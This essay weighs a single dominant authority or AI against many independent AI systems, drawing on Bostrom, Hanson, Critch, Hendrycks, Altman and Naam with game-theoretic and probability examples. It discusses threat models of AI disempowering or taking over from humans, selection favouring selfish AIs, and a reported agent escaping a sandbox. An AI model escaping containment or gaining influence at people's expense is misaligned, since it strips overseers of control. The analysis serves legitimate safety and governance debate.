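The main argument for a single final authority is that several independent powers can each act sensibly and still produce a result that all of them dislike, because none can bind the others. This argument doesn't depend on the authority being cleverer than everyone else. Bostrom thinks some such problems may have no solution as long as many independent agencies remain at the top. He lists four that could matter greatly for the future of humanity: arms races, a race to settle space, extreme inequality, and evolution towards forms of life that nobody would value. A good singleton could solve all four.

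### An arms race in numbers

Suppose two laboratories each choose between developing AI slowly, with thorough safety tests, and developing it fast. The numbers below are invented. Laboratory A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If laboratory B goes slow, laboratory A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going slow. Going fast is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by going slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither laboratory has to be reckless or malicious for it to happen, and a promise to go slow wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

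Now suppose an authority above both laboratories imposes a fine of 2 on going fast. A laboratory that goes fast then gets 2 if its rival goes slow and 0 if its rival goes fast, while going slow still yields 3 and 1. Each laboratory does better by going slow whatever the other does, so both get 3 and the authority never has to collect the fine. Any fine above 1 would have this effect if the authority always caught offenders. A fine of 2 works only if the authority catches them more than half the time, so even an all-powerful ruler would be of little use if it couldn't tell what the laboratories were doing.

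The standard reply is that the laboratories may not need a ruler if they face the same choice again and again. Each can go slow for as long as the other does, and go fast forever once the other has gone fast. Let δ be the weight that a laboratory gives to the next round compared with the current one. Permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A laboratory that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. It does at least as well by cooperating if

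3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Two laboratories that value the next round at least half as much as this one can therefore keep to the slow pace without a ruler, if each can observe what the other did. If a laboratory could hide its cheating for two rounds instead of one, the threshold would rise to about 0.71. Cooperation is also only one possible result. If each laboratory expects the other to go fast in every round, neither can gain by slowing down alone.

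The weight δ has to include the chance that there is a next round. If a laboratory values the next round 90 percent as much as this one but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this round settles the race for good, its effective weight is 0.45, and it will go fast. This is a serious problem for superintelligence, because the first laboratory to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. It would then have no later punishment to fear. The repeated game is therefore much less reassuring about a short race for one enormous prize than about a long race between near-equals.

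Communities have solved similar problems without a ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system, where each user gains by taking more but everyone loses if all of them do. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed shared resources for centuries under their own rules, although many economists had assumed that only state control or private ownership could prevent ruin. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them.

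In Ostrom's studies of shared resources, the arrangements that lasted usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. Ostrom also described failures, including crowded fisheries off the Turkish coast. The successful groups had at most about 15,000 members, all within one country. The small number of leading AI laboratories should make agreement easier, but secret training runs are harder to monitor than grazing cattle. Small first penalties also make sense only if everyone can survive the first offence, as they can when one farmer overgrazes a pasture but might not when a laboratory breaks an agreement on AI.

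### Sharing the prize before anyone wins it

In Bostrom's case about inequality, one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. He argues that a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. The winner might well become a singleton too, so this is not simply a case for one power over many.

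Suppose ten rivals have equal chances of winning a prize of 100. If they race, each wins 10 on average, and if they agree to share, each gets 10 for certain. Under the square-root utility used earlier, a guaranteed 10 is worth about 3.16, while a one-in-ten chance of 100 is worth 1. All ten should prefer to share, as long as they agree before anyone knows who will win. But a rival that puts its own chance above about 32 percent will prefer to race, and several rivals may be that confident at once.

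Enforcing the agreement is harder still, because once somebody has won, it has to restrain the one party that has outgrown all the others. An ordinary treaty is weakest in this situation because its members have to enforce it against one another. An authority could make the winner share if it was already in place and stronger than any member.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The danger in an arms race comes from what most rivals would choose to do, but other dangers may take only one reckless actor. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

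Bostrom's example is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to suppress the physics, but other scientists would rediscover it. Harsh penalties wouldn't deter everyone either, because in any large population a few people would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

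The number of actors matters even if each is very unlikely to cause a disaster. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent with ten actors and 63 percent with a thousand.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade.

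He distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, and a singleton would help with some more than others. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, individuals could cause mass destruction. A technology that made it safe to strike first would give a few powerful states a reason to attack. If climate change were much worse than it is, the harm would come from millions of people each doing a little damage. A technology might also carry a risk that nobody had foreseen. In 1954, the United States tested a bomb that its scientists expected to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of its ingredients. A singleton could make that kind of mistake too, but it could spend another ten years checking the calculations without worrying that an enemy would finish first.

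Bostrom argues that the world would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance to protect itself against all such discoveries. He imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Each state could in principle run its own system, but if a single person could start a pandemic that kills billions, one state that refused would endanger everyone. Some global body would have to be able to compel that state to comply.

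Waiting until the danger is obvious may also be risky. The nuclear powers have known for decades that their weapons could destroy them, and they still have many. Negotiations can take decades, but a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and offers no overall judgement on whether to build them. His argument gives a reason for a much stronger authority, but the strength of that reason depends on the probability of a black ball, which nobody knows, and on whether defences improve as quickly as weapons. Some dangers also have narrower remedies. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. This kind of remedy works only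 when the danger depends on something scarce, so it would not prevent one that depends on common materials such as glass and batteries.

### Hanson's model of a race through space

The economist Robin Hanson's model of a space race shows how competition could waste resources without violence. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he imagines colonists who travel in small craft called seeds. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and founds a colony that grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. An oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

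Suppose a colony has built up resources R by the time it launches. It pays a fixed cost F for a launch site and a cost C for each seed, so it can launch N = (R − F)/C seeds. Dust and cosmic rays destroy many of them on the way. If A seeds have to leave for one to survive the journey, then the average number of seeds that each colony delivers to new oases is

G = N/A

Colonists can choose how long to grow, how far to send their seeds, and how fast and sturdy to make them. Hanson asks which choices will prevail at the frontier after a very long time. Suppose some frontier colonies have a G of 2. Colonists could then leave a little earlier or aim a little farther, accept a lower G that is still above 1, and pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants would become the new frontier and could do the same, until G fell to 1 and the frontier was moving as fast as it could without dying out. A colony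 there might launch a million seeds and lose all but one. It puts its growth into speed, and a colony that kept more for its own enjoyment would fall behind.

Bostrom cites this model for the claim that a colonisation race would use up the "cosmic commons" unless a singleton prevented it. Hanson's aim was mostly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and the model doesn't imply that colonists will consume everything. Regions far behind the frontier can still contain large unused resources, because stragglers hurry to catch up with the leaders.

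The result also depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, whereas a civilisation sending probes very long distances could settle a huge region in a few generations. Selection at the frontier also acts on what colonists do, whatever their reasons. A civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives could expand at full speed first and create those lives later, so its values might not slow it down much. In a plainer account of the same problem, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

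### When competition selects against what people value

Bostrom (2004) thinks the same process could happen without anyone leaving Earth, and *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways it could go wrong. In the first, people become software by uploading their minds, then hand over their arithmetic, their messages and eventually their decisions to specialised programs. Those who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but competition rewards constant drudgery and leaves no room for love, art, play or friendship.

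A single country could try to prevent this by taxing the most extreme outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind it values. Bostrom objects that the country would then grow more slowly than rivals that cared only about growth. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth, and one grows at 12 percent a year while the other spends more on living well and grows at 10 percent. After a century, the slower one is nearly 14,000 times as rich as when it started, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 percent to about 14 percent.

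Bostrom would consider this a disaster even if the slower power survived, because most of the world's resources would go to purposes of little value. Someone who mainly wants every community to be free to live by its own ideals might be content with it, as long as the faster power never used its wealth to take the remaining resources, but Bostrom doubts that property rights would be secure enough to prevent that.

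He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, but he defines the term broadly enough that even a stable alliance of leading powers could be one. He doesn't claim to know that either scenario is the default. People have little evidence about which kinds of mind would be most efficient when minds are easy to copy and rearrange, and consciousness may turn out to be useful.

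### Competition between obedient AI systems

Much AI safety research is meant to make AI systems do what their owners want. Several researchers argue that even if it succeeds, competition between the owners could leave humanity powerless.

Critch (2021) presents this argument as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software companies sell tools that automate management, and firms that don't use them fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. Goods become so cheap that few people complain, and courts find it hard to identify any harm to consumers. When people finally realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them, and farmland,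 drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another some countries relax their regulations to attract business and the stricter ones have to follow. He calls the pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if the person in front changes several times. Shutting down one company would do little good if a competitor took over its role.

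The main objection is that shareholders need air too, and an AI that really obeyed a firm's owners could compete as hard as any other and then use the profits for their benefit. But it isn't clear that the firms in Critch's story obey anyone, since their real objectives are opaque results of training. One reviewer of the essay argues on similar grounds that the biggest problems concern what individual agents want, and that the essay distracts from them. Another reviewer, who admires the essay, thinks it overestimates how efficient markets are, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can resist changes they dislike.

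I think the story works better as one about pollution. Each owner gets all the profit from a new factory but suffers only a tiny part of the damage to the atmosphere, so AI systems that obey their owners perfectly could still make the air unbreathable. But governments already regulate pollution without a singleton, though with mixed success.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more generally that natural selection acts on any things, biological or not, that vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers copy and build on the ones that succeed. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that gain influence at people's expense, whatever their motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the example of an AI that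 does what its users ask by helping them build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, which leaves them with less control.

One objection to Hendrycks's argument is that people do most of the selecting. Farmers and hunters turned wolves into dogs by breeding the ones they liked, and developers likewise discard models that misbehave, which could make AI systems more docile over time. But breeders can select only for traits they notice and care about, so some popular dogs have trouble breathing. A developer in a close race may prefer a slightly more capable model to one that is easier to understand. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where competition is intense and harmful traits are hard to see. Common safety standards could reduce that competition and make those traits easier to see.

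*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on institutions than on the AI systems themselves. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without human work. About 60 percent of American output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced all these people, governments and firms would have less reason to care what the public wanted. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

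Competition could reduce people's influence even if every AI obeys. A firm that insists on human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers worries about falling behind its rivals. People might remain wealthy for a long time while this happens.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that institutions would keep one another in check, for example if governments taxed AI companies and gave the money to citizens. They reply that this only moves the problem, because citizens who live on government payments no longer have much economic power over the government, which now has economic power over them. This is a good reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but it doesn't show that voters would lose control of a state whose AI systems obeyed the law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios,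 points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people losing their jobs and influence might use their remaining power to interrupt AI progress.

### Where an enforceable agreement would be enough

An agreement is enforceable if its members can detect violations and make the violator lose more than it gained. The members keep their own power, and none of them has to rule the others. Such an agreement would solve the arms race in the example above. Enforcement fails if one violation can make the violator too strong to punish, or can do so much damage that punishment comes too late.

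| Problem | An agreement could be enough if | A singleton, or something close to it, may be necessary if |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Rivals can observe one another and expect the race to continue | One round can give the winner a decisive strategic advantage |
| Extreme inequality | The other parties together remain stronger than the winner | The winner can defy all the others combined |
| Weapons that individuals can make | A few suppliers control something essential | The materials are everywhere and one attack is enough |
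| Race through space | Everyone able to launch accepts limits before the first settlers leave | A single group can leave unnoticed and nobody can catch it |
| Harmful selection | Members control nearly all resources and can exclude those who break the rules | Outsiders can outgrow the members |
| Pollution by automated firms | Damage builds up slowly and regulators can measure it | Too many countries profit by refusing to join |

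Even where an agreement isn't enough, the authority could in theory have a very limited job. Bostrom's argument about black balls requires the power to prevent great wars and to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, but no power over schools, religion or most of the economy. However, a body able to stop any state from building a forbidden weapon must be able to overpower any state, and it could use that strength for other purposes.

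The case for a singleton is weakest on gradual disempowerment. A world authority without rivals would be free of one pressure to exclude people, because it could keep them in jobs and official posts that machines would fill more cheaply without losing ground to a competitor. But if it ran on AI labour and AI soldiers, it would depend on its citizens even less than an oil state does.

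## Why might many independent AI systems be better?

If nobody can overpower an authority, nobody can correct it against its will. Bostrom makes this point in the paper where he lists the advantages of a singleton, and most arguments for keeping several independent powers build on it.

### When a whole civilisation goes bad

Bostrom's warning has three premises:

1. Any government can go bad, including a singleton.
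2. When one state among many goes bad, the others limit the damage.
3. A singleton has no others around it.

He concludes that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. The second premise matters most. A bad singleton would lack the outside checks that can limit the harm done by a bad state. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, or other states may intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, and foreign inventions may gradually reach those who stay. Reformers can also point to a better-run country next door.

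The chance of recovery can matter as much as the chance of failure. If a good government has a chance f of going bad in a given year, and a bad one has a chance r of recovering, then over the long run the share of years under bad government is f/(f + r). With invented values of 1 percent for f and 5 percent for r, a state would be bad about 17 percent of the time. A singleton with the same f but an r of only 0.1 percent would be bad about 91 percent of the time. To do as well as the state, it would have to go bad 50 times less often. Anyone who favors a singleton therefore has to believe either that it would be extraordinarily reliable or that it could reform itself.

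Having several states also spreads the risk, provided that they fail independently. If each of ten states has a 10 percent chance of being bad, the chance that all ten are bad is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten for a singleton. On average, 10 percent of states are bad in either case, so spreading the risk makes no difference to someone who cares only about the average. Most of the protection also disappears if all ten governments rely on the same AI model and it fails in all of them at once.

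Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies inside it, so people could still move to another society or copy what it does. This would help people in a badly run society, but not if the singleton itself were bad, because it could close the borders between societies or make them all alike. A better reply is that the old remedies were never very dependable. Foreign armies have ruined countries as well as rescued them, and a bad state that is stronger than its neighbours may impose its system on them.

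A singleton could also have drawbacks even if it stayed good. Bostrom mentions that extra layers of bureaucracy could be inefficient, and that it would be dangerous if one group tried to create a singleton by force while its opponents still had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

### More than one attempt at alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a world with a single dominant AI needs "perfect zero-shot alignment", meaning that its builders must align it perfectly without any earlier examples at that level of power to learn from. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, and nobody could switch off or replace an AI that already dominated all its rivals. If several AI systems had similar power, one could go wrong while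 the others survived, and people could learn from the failure.

Suppose that each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, a 60 percent chance of a survivable failure, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer who gets only one attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time. Developers who can try again after each survivable failure succeed before a catastrophe with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent and the chance of a survivable failure is 30 percent, their chance of success falls to 43 percent. If no failure is survivable, they get only one attempt, and their chance of success is 30 percent.

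*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that the real situation is close to that last case. It presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. MIRI thinks such a system is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. If MIRI is right, a world with many AI systems wouldn't get a second attempt either.

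The calculation also leaves out what happens after the first success. Other developers would keep building, and each additional developer adds to the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. One developer's success protects everyone only if the others adopt its methods or its system can defend people against their systems.

Millidge's argument is much stronger if AI improves gradually, because people could still stop the systems that fail early. He expects returns to intelligence to be sublinear, meaning that doubling an AI's intelligence would less than double what it could achieve. He also points to physical limits on hardware and the small gaps between competitors. These are reasons to expect a world with many AI systems and to think it could survive its mistakes.

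OpenAI has already learned from some failures of this kind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a digest of a POLITICO interview, adds that OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed an internal alignment evaluation. But a company with no rivals could also learn from such events, and might even find it easier, since OpenAI says its pause came "at a real competitive cost".

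Rival developers add different designs, which may not share a flaw that the first developer has overlooked. Having more people use the same system doesn't add a different design. Altman observes in *The Gentle Singularity* that even a small misalignment can do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

### Whose values would one system serve?

A singleton could do exactly what its makers intended and still be a disaster, if their intentions were bad or merely mistaken. In an interview by Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligences would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. The argument against allowing this also depends on the premises that people with that much power often abuse it or make very large errors, and that the technology that gave them power could also prevent anyone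 from ever removing them. It follows that nobody should get so far ahead, however good their initial intentions.

Bostrom accepts that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could stop internal challenges. Past tyrannies were less stable, partly because their rulers died. Stalin, for example, died in March 1953, and his successor Khrushchev denounced him before the Communist Party in February 1956. An AI system need not age, so an AI tyranny might last longer than past tyrannies did.

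Lock-in would be harmful even under well-meaning rulers. A world authority that had permanently fixed its moral code in 1700 would probably have permitted slavery. One reply is that some lock-in is welcome, since few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery. The authority could also write a procedure for amending its other rules, but citizens couldn't enforce it against a ruler they can't overpower.

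"Aligned with human values" also doesn't specify which humans. The system might serve its owner, a majority of the world's people, each user separately, or whatever people would want after long reflection. These aims can conflict, for example when a majority wants to suppress a minority's religion. The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Wiblin, favours AI systems that have a general concern for others but don't promote a particular moral view, and suggests that they could help users reflect on their own values. This is a sensible policy for an assistant, but a system that governed would still have to decide questions that have no neutral answer, such as how to divide land or whether to allow abortion.

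Altman sees two ways for AI to go badly: people lose control of it, or somebody concentrates power in the name of safety. He told POLITICO that it would be unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports his view that fear of the first danger could bring about the second, because people who are frightened enough feel they must protect the world and will give up a lot of liberty for safety.

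Wheatley takes this as a reference to Amodei. But Amodei has mostly asked for more government regulation, which is different from rule by his company. A law that restricts every laboratory, including Anthropic, might even make it harder for one of them to dominate. The danger Altman describes is greatest if the people who enforce the law, or the company they trust most, escape the restrictions.

### Disagreement, consent and experiments in living

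A plural world might be better even if a singleton would govern competently. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people will always disagree about religion and morality, because they weigh the same evidence differently and have had different experiences. He thought only oppression could make a whole society agree on one complete moral view. He also held that a government is legitimate only if citizens can reasonably be expected to accept its constitution. By that standard, a superintelligent singleton that acted on one complete moral view would be illegitimate even if its view were correct, because it would rule many people by principles they reasonably reject.

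This is a strong objection to one kind of singleton, but it doesn't rule out a singleton with a narrower job. Rawls wanted people with different ideals to live under a single constitution, so an authority that prevented wars and otherwise left people alone might satisfy him. Somebody would still have to decide what preventing wars allowed the authority to do. If it suspected a religious community of hiding a dangerous weapon, it would decide for itself whether it had the power to search.

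A singleton would also raise a problem about consent. Some philosophers have held that people consent to a government by choosing to stay in its territory. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Hume had in mind poor people who could not afford to leave their country. Under a singleton that controlled the whole Earth, everybody would be in the sleeping man's position. But most people already gain little from being free to leave their country, because other countries won't admit them. Having several AI powers would therefore protect consent only if they let people move between them.

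John Stuart Mill gave a different reason for variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people make mistakes about how to live and differ in what suits them, so a society should allow "experiments in living" and see what works. To see the possible benefit, suppose the quality of a way of life is a random number between 0 and 1. One chosen at random has an average quality of 0.5, while the best of nine has an average of 0.9. If everyone can recognise and copy the best, they all gain.

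However, the worst of the nine experiments has an average quality of 0.1, and some people have to live in it until they can leave. Children never chose to be there. Mill thought society could interfere with individuals to prevent harm to others, which requires someone with the power to interfere. If several AI powers were each sovereign, one could run a tyranny and the others might be unable to stop it.

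Independent powers may also produce less variety than Mill's argument requires. Competition pushes them towards whatever methods make them strongest, as it did when states across the world adopted similar armies. A tolerant singleton could protect a community that would not survive such competition, but the community would then depend on the singleton remaining tolerant. In a plural world, it would depend on its own ability to defend itself or find allies.

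### Altman's trillion AIs

Altman said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in October 2026 that he preferred "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" in society to a single AI with an IQ of a trillion (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). He thinks society is remarkably robust because many people collaborate and keep one another in check. He used to worry that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, but now finds teams of agents more promising.

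He also has a political reason. In the Cheeky Pint transcript, he criticises his own industry for describing a future in which people have no job and no control over their lives. In Huxiu's translation of the same conversation, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), he rejects a future in which people live on a basic income and watch a small group in San Francisco decide for everyone.

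His argument assumes that AI systems could join society on roughly the terms that make human society robust. But a trillion of them would mean about 120 for every person alive, and they might restrain one another without protecting people. Altman seems to accept much of this. He thinks sandboxes and monitoring will work for a while, but that even with many AI systems, developers will eventually need great confidence that a model does what its operators intend and wants humans to stay in control.

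If the AIs are to stay "slightly superhuman", somebody also has to stop them from becoming much more capable. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin notes that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. If one laboratory could ignore the limit, it could build the dominant mind that Altman wants to avoid. His plural world therefore seems to need at least one rule that every developer has to obey.

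A trillion AIs could also all belong to one company. Even if ownership were wider, owners could have very unequal amounts of computation. Altman told Cheeky Pint that if one firm can spend $10,000 on computation for a problem and its competitor can spend $100,000, the result is obvious. According to Huxiu, he said that a single proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, cost OpenAI about $10 million. He also said that the gap between ordinary users and the most advanced ones keeps growing. Everyone could therefore have an AI system while only a few organisations could afford the reasoning that decides important contests.

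Altman's view suits his business. 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, describes another podcast on which he said OpenAI wants to be the platform that sells the best, most abundant and cheapest intelligence for others to build on. He expects to pay for training with modest profits on trillions of dollars of revenue. A trillion AIs in daily use would mean many sales. But OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, so outsiders can use them only on its terms. Parekh also points out that the Cheeky Pint interview appeared just after Anthropic filed to go public and days before the American elections.

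Warnings about AI can also benefit the companies that make them. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* argues that a company that warns about its own products is harder to legislate against. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that predictions of catastrophe let AI companies present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians. Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in it. Strict rules could protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, and Nvidia, which argues for open models, sells the chips that run them. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims against other evidence, but an argument for plurality can be sound even if the person making it profits from it.

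### Naam and the record of plural societies

Naam's stake is less obvious than Altman's. He is a science fiction writer and clean technology investor who spent thirteen years at Microsoft. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at three. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) describes how his father learned the extent of the Egyptian government's lies only after reading uncensored books in America. Naam thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI.

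He wants more kinds of plurality than Altman's trillion AIs would guarantee. He says competition between several companies with closed models is already much safer than having a single laboratory, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add protection. He thinks wide access helps people defend their computer systems. He also doubts that AI is a natural monopoly, because users can switch between language models more easily than between operating systems.

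In his July essay, Naam argues that historical evidence favours plurality because plural societies have been resilient and have improved people's freedom and well-being. He adds that over-concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century. New technologies from the printing press to the mobile phone did harm, but almost all of them improved life overall, so he wants extremely strong evidence from anyone who thinks AI is different.

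History supports part of this argument. Dictators who faced no opposition caused famines and mass killings that a free press or an election might have stopped. But the plural societies that Naam admires each have one government with final authority over its territory. Their success is evidence for elections, courts and competing firms, all of which a democratic world republic could have. Their success is much weaker evidence for having several sovereign powers with no government above them. Europe had that arrangement in 1914, and rivalry between its powers led to a war that killed millions.

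The history of technology can't rule out a small chance of extinction either. If each of 100 major inventions had carried an independent 3 percent chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all of them would have been about 5 percent, so a risk that high looks unlikely. But with a risk of 1 percent each, the chance of survival would have been about 37 percent, so our survival is compatible with risks that most people would refuse to take. Our survival is even weaker evidence because nobody would be here to write the history if one of the inventions had killed everyone.

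Both rivalry and tyranny may be more dangerous with superintelligence than the past would lead us to expect. Human rivals have roughly similar abilities and can't copy themselves, which may be why a balance between them is possible. AI systems might not stay so evenly matched. A tyrant with AI soldiers and officials also might not have to fear desertion.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Some prominent researchers already believe this. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who called 10 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction within 20 years. Paul Christiano, a researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke for himself in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He puts the chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the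 government could exist within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. He doesn't think any single current method is more likely than not to let people control it.

These are forecasts, and Naam can fairly answer that they are not extremely strong evidence. But his two standards conflict, because a 5 percent chance of extinction is surely material, yet it may be impossible to produce extremely strong evidence of it before it is too late. Accepting the forecasts would not automatically favour a singleton, since a single misaligned system could also kill everyone. Christiano wants the laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which they could do while remaining separate companies.

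While the evidence is inconclusive, what people should do depends on who bears the burden of proof. Naam places it on those who would restrict access to AI, whereas the OpenAI proposal would place it on developers who want to build something more capable. It seems most reasonable to place it on anyone who proposes an irreversible step. Giving one system permanent control is such a step, but so is publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

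## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

Suppose the world contains five equally powerful AI systems, and each has a probability of 0.1 of failing, meaning that it pursues aims that people did not intend and would not accept. If any one failure is fatal, civilisation survives only if all five systems work, so the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. That is four times the risk from a single system. But suppose the working systems can contain the failed ones as long as they outnumber them. Three systems then have to fail, and if they fail independently, the risk is

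10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

This is less than a tenth of the risk from a single system.

If all five systems share one fate, perhaps because they have the same hidden flaw, the risk is 0.1 in both cases, the same as for one system. If there is an even chance of a shared fate, the risk is halfway between 0.1 and what it would be if the systems failed independently.

| | Independent failures | Even chance of a shared fate | Certain shared fate |
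|---|---|---|---|
| **Any one failure is fatal** | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Three must fail** | 0.0086 | 0.054 | 0.1 |

When a single failure is enough to be fatal, the risk is lower if the systems tend to fail or survive together, because their failures coincide instead of happening one at a time. But when three systems must fail, that same tendency quickly removes most of the protection gained from having many. Even a one-in-ten chance that they all fail or survive together doubles the risk to about 0.018, and adding more systems could never bring it below 0.01. Whether many systems are safer than one therefore depends on how many must fail for the outcome to be fatal and how independent they are.

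### The balance of attack and defence

Every large human society contains some violent people, and most societies survive them because everyone else can join together to stop them. The same could be true of AI systems. If defence is about as easy as attack and most of the systems work as intended, they can find a rogue system and shut it down. If attack is much easier, one rogue system could do irreparable damage before the others reacted, as with Bostrom's "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

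The balance between attack and defense probably differs by type of attack. In computer security, defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does, and they can restore many damaged systems from backups, so one successful intrusion is rarely catastrophic. An engineered virus could be much harder to stop, because the attacker has to release it only once, while defenders may have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine more easily than its delivery. However, defenders don't have to prepare in secret as the attacker does. A rogue system can also choose where to attack, so excellent computer security would offer little protection if the same system could start a pandemic.

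Defenders might be able to use today's more limited AI systems to plan defences, test them in simulated attacks and build them before anyone creates a more dangerous system. They could also control far more factories, energy and computers than a rogue system that had to hide. But preparing these defences would take time, and they might not be ready if a developer built a much stronger system six months later.

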